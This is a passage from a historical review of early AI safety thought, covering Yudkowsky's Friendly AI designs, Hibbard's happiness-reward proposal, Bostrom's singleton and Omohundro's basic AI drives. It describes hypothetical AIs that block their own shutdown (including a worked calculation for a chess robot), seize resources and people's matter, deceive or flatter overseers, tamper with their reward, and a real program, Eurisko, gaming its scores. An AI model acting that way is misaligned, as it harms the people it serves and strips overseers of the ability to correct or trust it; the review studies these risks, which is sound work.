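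Friendly AIs need not waste resources, but they could still grow more slowly than ruthless ones. If a Friendly firm stopped bidding for farmland so that people would not go hungry, a rival that kept bidding would get the land. Yudkowsky wrote that even a builder who was sure that selfish AIs were more efficient should "take the performance hit and be done with it". Vinge had doubted that people competing with one another would ever do so.

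Yudkowsky could ask for this sacrifice because he expected the first AI able to redesign itself to improve so fast that it would have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. A Friendly AI in that position would have no rivals to lose to. If many AIs instead improved at about the same pace, they would keep competing, and the less considerate ones could still spread even though none had started out selfish.

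The same forecast led Yudkowsky to reject friendship based on mutual benefit, since a superintelligence would need nothing from people. One that felt it owed them something might "pension us off" with 1 percent of the galaxy. He admitted that this would be a decent settlement, but saw no reason why conditional kindness would be easier to build than unconditional.

### Supergoals and subgoals

In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness is the AI's only supergoal. The AI treats everything else, including its own improvement and survival, as a subgoal. It values a subgoal only as much as it expects the subgoal to contribute to Friendliness, so it has no reason to pursue one that stops contributing.

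He illustrated how a subgoal dies with an AI that wants to make a loud noise. During a thunderstorm it notices that flashes of light come before thunder, and it can flash a computer screen. It is 80 percent confident that flashes cause noise, and if they do, it expects a noise after 95 percent of them. If a noise is worth 100 and a flash costs 1, then leaving aside the small chance of real lightning, trying is worth

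0.80 × 0.95 × 100 − 1 = 75.

The AI flashes the screen and hears nothing. Of 100 possible worlds, its theory was right in 80, but a noise would have followed in 76 of those. That leaves 4 worlds in which the theory is right and 20 in which it is wrong, so confidence falls to 4/24, or about 17 percent. After a second silence it falls to about 1 percent. The expected benefit of another flash is then about 0.94, less than the cost, so the AI stops without needing to feel frustrated.

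The danger comes when programmers turn one of their own subgoals into the AI's supergoal. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose only supergoal is to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. It converts the solar system into computing equipment, killing everyone. The programmers wanted the proof so that people could read it, but they left that reason out of the AI's goals. He thought a traffic controller with the bare goal of reducing congestion might start running over pedestrians to speed up the cars, because nothing in its goal marked this as bad. Wiener's bottle factory failed in the same way.

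Yudkowsky's remedy was to give the AI the reasons for an instruction along with the instruction itself. People who decide to cross a street do not worry that they will pave it over, because they know why they want to cross. A Friendly AI would need the same understanding of what its programmers wanted.

### Goals the AI could be wrong about

An AI ordinarily judges a change to its goals by the goals it already has, so it resists correction of bad goals as much as damage to good ones. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would accept correction but still resist damage, and he proposed three ways of representing goals to achieve this.

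The first is **external reference semantics**, in which the AI treats its supergoals as uncertain beliefs about what Friendliness really is. If a programmer types in a goal, the AI learns that this programmer thinks the goal is correct. That is good evidence that the goal is correct, but the programmer could be mistaken.

The second, **shaper/anchor semantics**, has the AI look at the motives behind the evidence. An anchor is a particular judgement that the programmers give the AI, and a shaper is one of the causes that led them to make that judgement. For example, a programmer may give the AI a goal he is secretly ashamed of. If the programmers have also told the AI what counts as a good way to make decisions, it can notice that the goal doesn't meet their own standard and give the goal less weight.

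The third, **causal validity semantics**, extends the same scrutiny to the AI's entire design. A line of code has no authority merely because it is there. Writing a craving for ice cream into the program would work only if typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream" at the keyboard would have worked equally well. A goal that appeared because radiation flipped a bit in memory would have no authority, because nobody meant to put it there.

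A traffic controller can show how the AI would accept a correction. Suppose it is 90 percent sure that it should minimize delays to drivers, and gives a 10 percent chance to a rival view, that it should minimize delays to everybody, including people waiting to cross. It has two ways to time the lights:

| Plan | Value if only drivers count | Value if everybody counts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cars moving | 10 | 0 |
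| Give pedestrians longer | 8 | 10 |

At first the AI prefers to keep the cars moving, which has an expected value of 9 against 8.2 for the other plan. Then the programmers tell it that everybody counts. Yudkowsky worked through the effect of such a statement on a belief about curiosity, and the same figures can serve here. If the statement is true, there is a 90 percent chance that the programmers will make it. If it is false, the chance that they will make it by mistake is only 0.01 percent. In 100,000 possible worlds, they say it truly in 9,000 and falsely in 9. The AI's confidence that everybody counts therefore rises from 10 percent to

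9,000 / 9,009 ≈ 99.9 percent.

The AI now values keeping the cars moving at about 0.01 and giving pedestrians longer at about 10, so it changes the lights. It has no reason to resist the correction, because it treats what the programmers told it as useful information. A controller with the fixed goal of helping drivers would still value the two plans at 10 and 8 after the same correction. If it expected the programmers to rewrite its goal, it would have a reason to stop them.

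The result depends heavily on the starting beliefs. An AI that gave the rival view only one chance in ten million would raise that to about 0.09 percent after the same statement, and would keep the cars moving. Yudkowsky also saw that an AI convinced from the start that programmers' statements were worthless might not respond to any amount of reassurance. The programmers would also have to make clear what the beliefs were about. An AI that took Friendliness to mean whatever the programmers said could satisfy its goal by tricking them into saying something convenient.

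The design is also circular, because the AI has to use its present goals to judge where those goals came from. Yudkowsky accepted that some of this circularity might be unavoidable, but argued that a goal system built to examine itself has no reason to judge itself leniently. That is true of an AI whose central goals are roughly right, but one whose idea of a good reason was badly wrong from the start could examine itself thoroughly and still approve of what it found.

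### Injunctions and shared safeguards

Yudkowsky wanted an AI, while it was still young and ignorant, to follow some rules, which he called injunctions, even when its own reasoning went against them. An ordinary example is leaving for the airport half an hour early. The extra time is usually wasted, but arriving half an hour late can mean losing the price of the ticket and a day's plans.

An "ethical injunction" allows no exceptions, because an AI that thinks it has found one is more likely to be wrong than right. Yudkowsky's main example was a rule against hiding anything from the programmers. Suppose that out of a thousand young AIs, one would find a good reason to deceive its programmers, and twenty would find a bad reason that seemed just as convincing. An AI that was convinced would then have about a 5 percent chance of being right, and could work this out in advance. Yudkowsky thought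 human history supported a similar rule against believing that the end justifies the means, since people who believe it are so often wrong about the end.

The AI could also help to enforce the rule, perhaps by helping to build a "flight recorder" that writes its thoughts in readable form to storage it cannot alter, so that any plan to deceive would be on record before the AI could carry it out. Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to agree to this. If asked how far to trust another AI that was new and untested, it would recommend precautions, and because it had no special attachment to itself, it should recommend the same precautions for itself.

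This is the most useful consequence he drew from the absence of selfishness, but it is fragile. He admitted that an AI that had stopped being Friendly would probably ignore its injunctions. The recorder might still reveal this, if somebody read the record in time and understood it. He also wanted the ban on concealment to lapse once the AI was far more intelligent than people, and the AI would have to judge when that was. He thought it could judge this honestly because it would not be tempted to overrate itself.

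### Wisdom tournaments

Yudkowsky worried that an AI which had always been good might be easily led astray. He suspected that people had needed science and moral philosophy largely because they were biased and selfish, and that they had become wiser by struggling against these faults. An AI without these faults might never develop the same wisdom.

He therefore proposed "wisdom tournaments", in which an AI works out what it would have done without some of its advantages. It might imagine itself running on unreliable hardware, with false information about ethics and "an instinct to kill and destroy". If the imagined version fails to return to Friendliness, the AI looks for a general method that would have corrected it. The method must not depend on knowing the answer beforehand, or the exercise would teach the AI nothing about unforeseen problems.

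A detailed simulation of a hostile AI is itself a hostile AI, and confining it to a restricted part of the computer would put only one small barrier in its way. Yudkowsky admitted he was not sure how to solve this problem. His best idea was a "shadowself" whose every thought the real AI could read and stop. He wanted one layer of safeguards able to handle trouble twice as bad as anyone expected, and a second for trouble ten times as bad. If the first layer failed, the AI should give up wisdom tournaments, perhaps permanently. He considered the tournaments suitable only for mature AIs, so they could not help programmers decide whether a young AI was ready to mature.

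### Eurisko's bad rules

Yudkowsky took his example of a real program that undermined its own goals from the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, who described his program Eurisko in 1983. Eurisko invented new rules of thumb and scored each one for its worth. One of the first rules it invented quickly reached nearly the highest possible score, 999. Lenat's team was excited at first and could not see what made the rule so good. They found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers.

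The rules could change any part of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard that Lenat added. He finally sealed off a small section that the rest of the program could not modify. Another rule called for deleting every rule the machine had invented, on the grounds that they were all terrible. By luck, that rule was one of the first Eurisko deleted, which solved the problem.

Yudkowsky thought that sealing off the goals would work for early AI but not for an AI that could redesign itself completely. He expected that AI's own understanding to protect its goals instead. An AI that knew what its scores were for would see that raising them dishonestly would not achieve the real goal. If it predicted a future in which it felt enormous pleasure because its goal system had broken down, it would think "Uh oh" and prevent that future. Until the AI could make such predictions, he wanted the programmers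 to teach it that changing its own goal system was dangerous.

The rule that stole credit was more like the parasites in Ray's Tierra than a disloyal servant. It did well only because the scoring rewarded what it happened to do, not because it planned to deceive Lenat. Even inside a single program, competition for a score can favour something nobody wanted. Yudkowsky's answer applies to an AI that makes all its changes deliberately and with foresight, which Eurisko did not.

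### Breeding a chess player

Some people expected programmers to produce advanced AI by artificial evolution, and took this as proof that it would have human instincts. Yudkowsky doubted that evolution was a good method. He described natural selection as trial and error without intelligence or foresight, in which every change is random. An AI that could think could do better. If it had 1,000 units of computing power and each test needed 10, it could test 100 random changes, or use 90 units to think about each of ten changes before testing them, or use 990 to think about a single one. He expected random changes to make sense only for very small pieces of a program.

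Yudkowsky also considered what would happen if somebody used evolution anyway. Suppose a programmer makes many copies of an AI, changes each one at random, tests them at chess, and copies the winners for another round. Anything that does not help win at chess would gradually disappear, including any concern for people. With enough computing power, this process might eventually produce a superintelligence, but he thought it probably would not be Friendly and said he did not know what it would be.

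The process would not produce a will to survive either. The AI would develop an instinct to protect its pawns, which come under attack in every game, but not its own memory, which nothing in the test threatens. A wish to reproduce would also be useless, since winning is the only way to reproduce. Even if the first AI wanted to win at chess only in order to have descendants, selection would reduce this to the simpler goal of winning.

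The chess example corrects a common mistake about the evolutionary version of the argument by showing that selection favours whatever the test rewards, which need not be a survival instinct. But the chess players lack that instinct because the programmer alone decides which of them to copy, based only on the score. The programs in Tierra had no such supervisor, and selection there favoured programs that stole from others. An AI that could copy itself to other computers, or persuade people not to delete it, would face conditions much more like Tierra's than those of a chess tournament.

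Yudkowsky also imagined a tournament that Friendly AIs ran among themselves. Each would compete hard because it wanted the next generation to be more capable and still Friendly, so selfishness would not make it try harder. They could inspect every mutation and reject the harmful ones, most of which he expected to be easy to spot. The few that were hard to spot are more worrying, because the tournament would preserve any that escaped inspection and improved performance.

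### The Sysop

Yudkowsky called the first superintelligent Friendly AI a "Transition Guide". It would develop nanotechnology safely and guide humanity through the Singularity. It might then create, or become, a "Sysop", short for system operator. A Sysop would control all the matter in the space humans occupied, as an operating system controls a computer.

Under a Sysop, any attempt to kill, injure or alter another person without permission would fail, much as an attempt to break the law of conservation of momentum fails. Within their own space, people could do as they liked. Yudkowsky based this on volition, his term for what each individual wants for himself or herself. Death would be wrong only if the person did not want to die.

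Yudkowsky knew this left hard cases. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, a citizen who goes mad may suffer for thousands of years, because nobody may intervene without consent and the citizen is too damaged to give it. Yudkowsky quoted the passage and added questions in brackets, such as why the citizen had not authorized help in advance. He thought a Friendly AI would have to be able to argue about such cases as well as any human.

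Most people would object to giving anyone so much power. Yudkowsky replied that people are right to fear powerful humans, because humans evolved a tendency to abuse power, but that an AI without this tendency might not need the same limits. The case for the Sysop therefore depends on his argument about selfishness. The Sysop would also end Darwinian competition, since no machine could take what people needed without their consent. But if its idea of consent or harm were slightly wrong, nobody could correct it. Yudkowsky called the scenario an arguable consequence of altruism and did not make it part of the design.

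### Regulation, relinquishment and selective support

Alex_Altair's later online summary, also titled *Creating Friendly AI*, gives some of the comparisons Yudkowsky used to argue against regulation and relinquishment and for selective support. Unlike other powerful technologies, AI can be given a conscience, and a Friendly AI could help with later dangers. Success depends more on understanding than on computing power. However, more powerful computers help programmers with little understanding to build AI by brute force, which makes AI in general easier to build relative to Friendly AI.

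The last point is a good reason to fund careful projects early, and to worry about delay if computers keep improving while a ban holds back the programmers who obey it. But it does not count against every kind of regulation. If faster computers favour careless builders, limiting computing power would reduce their advantage and give careful builders more time to think.

### Unselfish and still dangerous

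The Riemann Hypothesis example shows that an AI can be dangerous even without evolved selfishness. The machine had no instinct for self-preservation and no dislike of people, but it needed the matter they were made of, and none of its goals required it to leave them alone. Yudkowsky noted that turning the solar system into computing equipment would serve many different goals, even if the last few planets added almost nothing, and gave this as the main reason to make sure the first superintelligence was Friendly. Omohundro (2008) later argued more generally that goal-driven machines would resist being switched off and seek resources unless people designed them very carefully.

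Yudkowsky's rejection of the Darwinian premise removes the evolutionary argument that advanced machines must be selfish. It does not affect the ecological argument, in which machines take what people need without any ill will, so conflict remains possible. The outcome then depends on the supergoal, which programmers would have to get nearly right before the AI became too powerful to correct.

Yudkowsky had little evidence that they could. No working program used his design, and he offered several of its claimed advantages as challenges for others to refute. One was that a well-designed AI with purely Friendly goals would never run more than 1 percent slower than one with a looser goal system. He also believed that his method of learning from failed actions was mathematically consistent, but wrote that he "can't be bothered to prove this result" and promised to name in that section anyone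 who sent him a proof or disproof first.

Yudkowsky soon became dissatisfied with *Creating Friendly AI*. By 2004 he had replaced its account of what a Friendly AI should aim at, and he later told readers to regard anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He also changed his mind about mathematics. In 2001 he held that any kind of thinking simple enough to formalize mathematically was too simple to contribute much to intelligence, but his institute later spent years looking for mathematical theories of how a self-modifying AI should reason.

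Yudkowsky later reversed the policy conclusions of *Creating Friendly AI* more completely than its other claims. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide, government-enforced halt to training the largest AI systems, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He never took back the claim that an AI need not resemble an evolved creature. In 2001 he had seen that as a reason to hope that designers could make an AI kind, but he came to see it mainly as a reason to expect that an AI would not care about people at all.

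## Competing designs and the turn from selection to goals, 2001–2008

*Creating Friendly AI* explained how an AI might learn what Friendliness is, but said much less about what Friendliness would turn out to be. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin published a simpler answer that same year, which was that the machine should want people to be happy. By 2004 Yudkowsky had a different answer. Meanwhile, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether any such goal could last if machines kept competing with one another.

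### Hibbard's reward for human happiness

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. A program learning checkers might get 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Hibbard wanted the reward to come from human happiness. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* quotes his proposal of 2001, in which fairly simple machines first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers then build the finished recognizer into a more intelligent machine, which learns in a loop:

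1. The machine predicts how each available action would affect people, and takes the one that promises the most reward.
2. The recognizer observes the people, and gives a positive reward if they are happy and a negative one if they are unhappy.
3. The machine corrects its predictions and starts again.

A machine that learns from people's reactions has to work out which of its many earlier actions earned a bad reward. If it gives a child sweets, for example, the child may smile at the time and cry at the dentist a year later. In a December 2002 message, Hibbard argued that a sound design would make that connection with an internal simulation of the world, and that Yudkowsky was criticizing a design without one.

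Like Yudkowsky, Hibbard thought that competitive motives came from human evolution and that designers need not copy them. But he expected companies and armies to build machines that learned from profit or military success. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he therefore called for a broad political movement to regulate machines' goals.

### The smiley-face objection

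Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, predicted that an AI trained on pictures of smiling people would cover the solar system with tiny molecular smiley faces. A recognizer learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones, which may not be what its trainers had in mind. Yudkowsky liked to illustrate this with a story, possibly invented, about an army program trained to pick out photographs containing tanks. The photographer had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days, and the program had learned to recognize clouds. Similarly, someone training a machine to recognize happy people would be unlikely to include a molecular smiley face as a negative example.

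Hibbard replied in 2006 that this assumed an absurdly poor recognizer. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer better than any human, and that humans can easily tell a molecule from a happy person.

But a machine seeking reward has a reason to look for its recognizer's mistakes. Suppose the recognizer misclassifies one situation in a million. Its builders could test it for months and find nothing wrong. A machine that considers a billion situations will come across about a thousand errors, and if one of those situations is easy to bring about, the machine can earn more reward by producing it than by making people happy. Even if the machine knows the recognizer is wrong, it has no reason to stop, because its reward depends on the recognizer's output.

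Hibbard had already changed the design by then. His 2004 version replaced the fixed recognizer with two layers of learning. In one layer, people's expressions of agreement reward the machine for recognizing happiness correctly. In the other, the happiness it recognizes rewards its actions. For example, the machine might classify a heavily sedated patient as happy. If her family disagreed, their response would correct the recognizer, which was impossible in the 2001 design, and the machine would stop giving sedatives.

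This works while people can see what the machine is doing and judge it honestly. But the machine can also earn their agreement by flattering or deceiving them. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after a few days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal limiting flattery.

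In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a more serious problem, that the machine would maximize its reward by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument but called it moot. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* points out that an agent whose only goal is reward may also bypass people altogether by seizing control of its own reward function, much as one of Eurisko's rules took credit for other rules' discoveries.

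Hibbard remained more hopeful than Yudkowsky about learning. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he argued that people learn what others value by living close to them for a long time, and that much more intelligent machines should be able to learn it too. That is plausible, but a machine could also use what it learned against people, as a confidence trickster does, so Hibbard still needed a reward that would make the machine act in line with those values.

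### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's alternative begins with an example with two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

Extrapolating somebody's volition means predicting what that person would want after certain improvements. Yudkowsky listed four:

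- **Knowing more.** Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- **Thinking faster.** With another week to think, Fred would find a much easier way to reach a banana than the one he has planned.
- **Being more the person one wishes to be.** Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing. The AI would not count the murder as something Fred wants.
- **Having grown up farther together.** The AI predicts how people would influence one another, because nobody forms all their opinions alone.

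The AI would do this for everyone alive and act where the results agreed, which is what "coherent" means in the name. Suppose the people of a village keep falling ill. Ana wants a deeper well, Ben wants a doctor, and Cleo wants to move away. None of them knows that a lead pipe is poisoning their water. If they did, all three would want to replace the pipe, so their extrapolated wishes converge and the AI can help. They also disagree about which day should be the weekly day of rest, because each has a different religion. The AI predicts that no amount of learning or discussion would lead them to agree, so it should leave the choice open.

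Coherence, as Yudkowsky described it, depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it. He thought that a weak, confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. If the minority cares ten times as much, the weighted totals are 60 for the majority and 100 for the minority. He gave no formula for measuring or combining such preferences, and he called his own quantities ad hoc.

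He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. His example was a predicted 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. This prediction would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying all of it.

This was meant only as a starting point, which Yudkowsky called an "initial dynamic". The AI would find out what system people wanted in its place, and might replace itself with a constitution, a different AI or nothing. The programmers would not have to write down a correct morality. Yudkowsky thought any attempt to do so would leave most of it out, because human psychology has hundreds of drives and a list of ten commandments could cover at most ten. An AI that followed such a list might protect people from all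 harm by taking away their liberty.

Yudkowsky hoped that the scheme would also give people less reason to compete over who built the first superintelligence. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers asking what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. They could not expect him to follow the Qur'an. At most they could hope that he would distrust his own opinions and consult everybody, and he would want the same of them. Teams that all followed this advice would have less to fear from one another. But the argument works only on builders who suspect they might be wrong, and it does not remove the profits of finishing first. Yudkowsky said he did not know whether cautious projects would still find something to fight over.

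### Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition

People may not converge, partly because they disagree about what would improve them. To make a friend wiser, one person might recommend a statistics course and another church. Yudkowsky proposed starting with knowledge and speed of thought, then asking the improved people what they meant by wisdom. The result could still depend on which facts they learned first. He accepted that different starting points might lead to different stable outcomes, responding "okay. Whatever", so long as people ended up somewhere good to live.

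Convergence might be worse than disagreement if most people turned out to be selfish. Yudkowsky considered a world in which 80 percent of extrapolated humanity votes to deprive the other 20 percent of any say, and called it "a real possibility". A reader, Christian Rovner, said this made him very uncomfortable. Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into the initial dynamic because he expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

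Yudkowsky instead proposed an off switch. A "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, without steering the AI, since steering would amount to taking over the world. The judge would catch an obvious disaster, but would also have to tell a disaster from an improvement that merely looked shocking. Yudkowsky pointed out that most Americans of 1800, including many opponents of slavery, would have been horrified by the America of 2000.

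Yudkowsky argued against giving each person what he or she would want individually. A collective system could choose to become an individual one, but an individual system could not become collective, so any mistake in the rules between individuals would be permanent. He also worried that an AI that extrapolated only a six-month-old's own mind, which has no wish to become an adult, might turn the infant into something no parent would recognize.

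The predictions also posed a problem, because a simulation of Fred detailed enough to predict his mature opinions might itself be a person, whom the AI would create and then delete. Yudkowsky thought rougher models might be enough for questions on which nearly everybody agreed, but he admitted that avoiding conscious simulations might bias the results, and told readers to ask him again in a year.

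Yudkowsky did not claim to know how to build any of it. Engineers could measure Hibbard's reward, but a powerful machine could obtain it without doing people any good. Coherent extrapolated volition was much closer to what people would want from a superintelligence, though nobody could compute it. Yudkowsky feared that people would enjoy arguing about its results instead of working on the technical problems, so he charged subscribers to his mailing list $10 to argue about them for 48 hours.

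### Bostrom's case for a singleton

A machine built to pursue what is good for people may still have to compete with machines that aren't. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom, then at Oxford, disputed the reassuring belief that evolution tends to produce ever more valuable forms of life. He described two ways in which it could keep producing intelligence while eliminating everything people care about.

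In one of Bostrom's scenarios, people have moved their minds into computers and can buy mental abilities as separate modules. Each module a mind buys, whether for arithmetic, language or planning, saves it effort and makes it more competitive. Eventually the most successful systems may be collections of modules in which nobody is conscious. George Eliot's narrator had imagined a similar planet, but in Bostrom's scenario it results from a series of individually sensible purchases.

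In the other scenario, the minds remain conscious but never enjoy themselves. Humour, music, sport and friendship take time, and some may have evolved partly as hard-to-fake displays of health or intelligence. Minds that could inspect each other directly might not need such displays, and minds that spent all their time on work would outgrow the rest.

Suppose that playful agents and joyless ones start with equal wealth, and that the playful agents' wealth grows by 4 percent a year and the joyless agents' by 5 percent. After 500 years the joyless agents own about 120 times as much, and the playful ones hold less than 1 percent of the total. Like the slower bacteria in Lewontin's broth, the playful agents keep growing while there is room to expand. Once that room runs out, the joyless agents can start taking what the playful ones have.

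A single country could subsidize play, but it would then grow more slowly than its neighbours. Bostrom concluded that if selection favoured joyless agents, only a singleton could stop it. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent competition that threatens it. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a dominant AI. It could tax joyless agents rather than forbid them. In the example, a tax that took a fifth of their growth would lower their growth rate to 4 percent, and their share would stop rising.

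The singleton would have to exist before the joyless agents became strong enough to resist the tax. It would also have to control its own members, since any region that secretly stopped collecting would gain on the others.

The lack of competition becomes a problem if a singleton goes wrong. People have escaped bad governments by moving abroad, and rival states have defeated some of those governments. Under a singleton there would be nowhere to move and no rival, so a cruel or merely mistaken one might last as long as there were people. The merit of Bostrom's proposal therefore depends on the values of whoever is in charge. Yudkowsky's Sysop would have been a singleton, and his scheme offers one way to choose those values.

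### How much selection?

Perry Metzger, a computer programmer, had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravitation. As long as resources were limited and competitors could pass on their characteristics, he argued, there would be selection pressure. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, asked how much there would be. He answered with an equation named after the American population geneticist George Price:

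Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z)

Here z is a measurable trait, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. An individual's number of offspring is w, and the average number is w̄, so w/w̄ is relative fitness. Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. It is calculated here by multiplying each individual's difference from average fitness by its difference from the average trait value, then averaging the products.

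Suppose half the robots in a population use 2 units of energy each and leave one copy, while the other half use 4 units and leave three copies. The average robot uses 3 units and leaves two copies, so the relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5. The covariance is

½ × (−0.5)(−1) + ½ × (0.5)(1) = 0.5.

The next generation should therefore use 3.5 units on average. Counting the robots gives the same answer, because there are now three robots that use 4 units for every one that uses 2, and (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 3.5.

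Selection has little effect when individuals barely differ. If the two kinds had used 2.99 and 3.01 units and left the same numbers of copies, the average would have risen by only 0.005. A robot's traits would also fail to spread if it discovered something that doubled every robot's offspring, because relative fitness would stay the same.

In this form the equation also assumes that offspring match their parents. If only half of each difference passes to the next generation, the average rises by 0.25 instead of 0.5, and after four generations one-sixteenth of an ancestor's advantage remains. Yudkowsky thought companies were in this position. They compete and sometimes fail, and a few produce spin-offs, but much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who cannot be copied into a spin-off. By contrast, DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation.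 A gene that gives a 3 percent advantage may need 768 generations to spread through a population, and it has to stay intact throughout.

Bankruptcy removes bad companies, so the survivors are better than average. Yudkowsky compared this to stars, since short-lived stars are harder to find in the night sky but don't pass their short lives on to other stars. He therefore credited the complicated features of successful companies mainly to the people who designed them. One reader objected that companies copy good ideas from each other without having offspring. Another replied that such copying is slow and patchy, since few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control after decades of effort to teach it.

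Yudkowsky showed that engineers could prevent self-copying machines from evolving, even though machines that copy themselves exactly ought to be much better candidates for evolution. The Foresight Institute had recommended encrypting a nanodevice's building instructions so that changing one bit would scramble all of them. A copying error would then produce a device that could not build anything, instead of one that built something slightly different.

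Some errors might still pass through the hardware. Freitas and Merkle quote Chris Phoenix's warning that a faulty robot arm could build other arms with the same fault, even though the blueprint never changed. Yudkowsky imagined a useful fault of this kind, which shortened the time a device needed to copy itself from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. The improved devices would need about 100 million generations to get one generation ahead. But if each device contains a billion atoms, about 236 doublings would use up every atom in the visible universe. The devices would run out of matter long before the improved ones gained a generation, and unless old devices kept dying, there would be no new generations to select.

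The table below sets out his main conditions, with Ray's Tierra added for comparison.

| Condition | Companies | Encrypted nanodevices | Programs in Tierra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals differ | Greatly | Hardly at all | Yes, through random changes |
| Some leave many more copies | Few leave any | No | Yes |
| Traits last for many generations | No | Yes | Yes |
| New individuals keep replacing old ones | Slowly | Only until matter runs out | Constantly |

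Evolution needs these conditions to build something complicated, but it can do harm with much less. A commenter on *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* imagined nanobots that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If a single mutation left one nanobot without a working circuit and its offspring inherited the defect, they would keep multiplying without needing any new machinery.

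Somebody could also design Bostrom's joyless agents directly, without their having to evolve from playful ones. Competition would then only have to increase their share of the population. So Yudkowsky's conditions do not refute Bostrom, though they make it much less likely that natural selection would turn accurately copied, considerate machines into ruthless ones.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, removed the need for selection altogether. On 3 March 2008 he gave a talk at the University of Memphis, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, later published as a transcript. The paper behind it, Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, begins with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Its builders have given it no fear of death and no ambition. It has no ancestors and no competitors, but it can predict the results of its actions and chooses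 whatever leads to the most good chess. The rest follows from that:

1. A robot that is switched off plays no chess, so it should prevent people from switching it off.
2. More computing power would improve its chess, and money and electricity would give it more computing power, so it should acquire them. Nothing in its goal tells it to care whose they are.
3. If somebody made it want to play checkers as well, it would play less chess, so it should protect its goal.
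4. Two robots can play more chess than one, so it should copy itself.

Suppose the robot expects to play 10,000 more games if it stays on, and its owner is about to switch it off for good. Blocking the switch would take up the time of 20 games and has a 50 percent chance of working. The robot compares no further games with

0.5 × 10,000 − 20 = 4,980.

It blocks the switch for the same reason that it protects its queen.

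Omohundro called these behaviours drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Other writers call the aims behind them instrumental goals. Computing power was such a goal in Yudkowsky's Riemann Hypothesis example. Omohundro claimed that almost any final goal would produce much the same instrumental goals in any design powerful enough to pursue it.

Omohundro's argument revived most of what Butler's successors had feared. The machine he describes protects itself, acquires resources and multiplies, although natural selection never acted on it. The ecological version of the argument had only assumed that machines would seek the resources people live on. Omohundro gave a reason why they would, even if they were built only to play chess.

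His machines might not evolve much, even though they copy themselves. A robot that protects its goal would want its copies to share that goal, and would check them for errors. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a few exceptions. For example, a system that had become very poor might accept payment to change its goals and promote a marketer's products if it would otherwise be shut down.

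### How strong the drives would be

Omohundro later complained that people argued "vociferously" against something his nine-year-old nephew understood. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled audience members standing up, red in the face and screaming. Some critics raised better objections.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a program's goal has meaning only within the search space its programmers defined. An ordinary chess program chooses only among legal moves, so it will never consider guarding its power cable, however much computing power it has. The chess example is correct, and it shows that skill alone does not produce the drives. But Omohundro was writing about a robot that can act in the world and predict what will happen there, including if someone reaches for its switch. Programs that can browse the web and run commands on a computer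 have a search space much closer to his robot's.

A stronger objection is that the logic holds but may not prove much. If the robot wants only to win this afternoon's game, it loses nothing by being switched off tonight. If it wants to play chess only with its owner's permission, stealing a computer will not help. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine what rational agents would do if their desires were picked at random. He found that they would tend to preserve their desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open for later. He did not find a general tendency to preserve themselves or gather resources, and concluded that the tendencies he found give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe.

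However, people build machines to do particular jobs rather than giving them random goals, and most jobs require the machine to stay on and use resources. Builders can add limits, but they must set them carefully. Suppose they try to make the chess robot accept being switched off by programming it to value that outcome as highly as playing 10,001 games. The robot would then prefer being switched off to playing its 10,000 games, and would have a reason to provoke its owner into switching it off. If the value were set at 9,999 games instead, the robot would have a slight reason to resist.

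The drives also don't determine how a machine would treat people whose resources it wanted. Omohundro described the drives as economic pressures, which a machine can resist if it accepts some loss. Trade often takes fewer resources than theft. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics, so highly capable machines would be less dangerous than Omohundro feared. But as with Moravec's Exes, such fairness might not extend to people who had nothing to offer.

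## Whether natural selection applies to AI systems, 2023–2026

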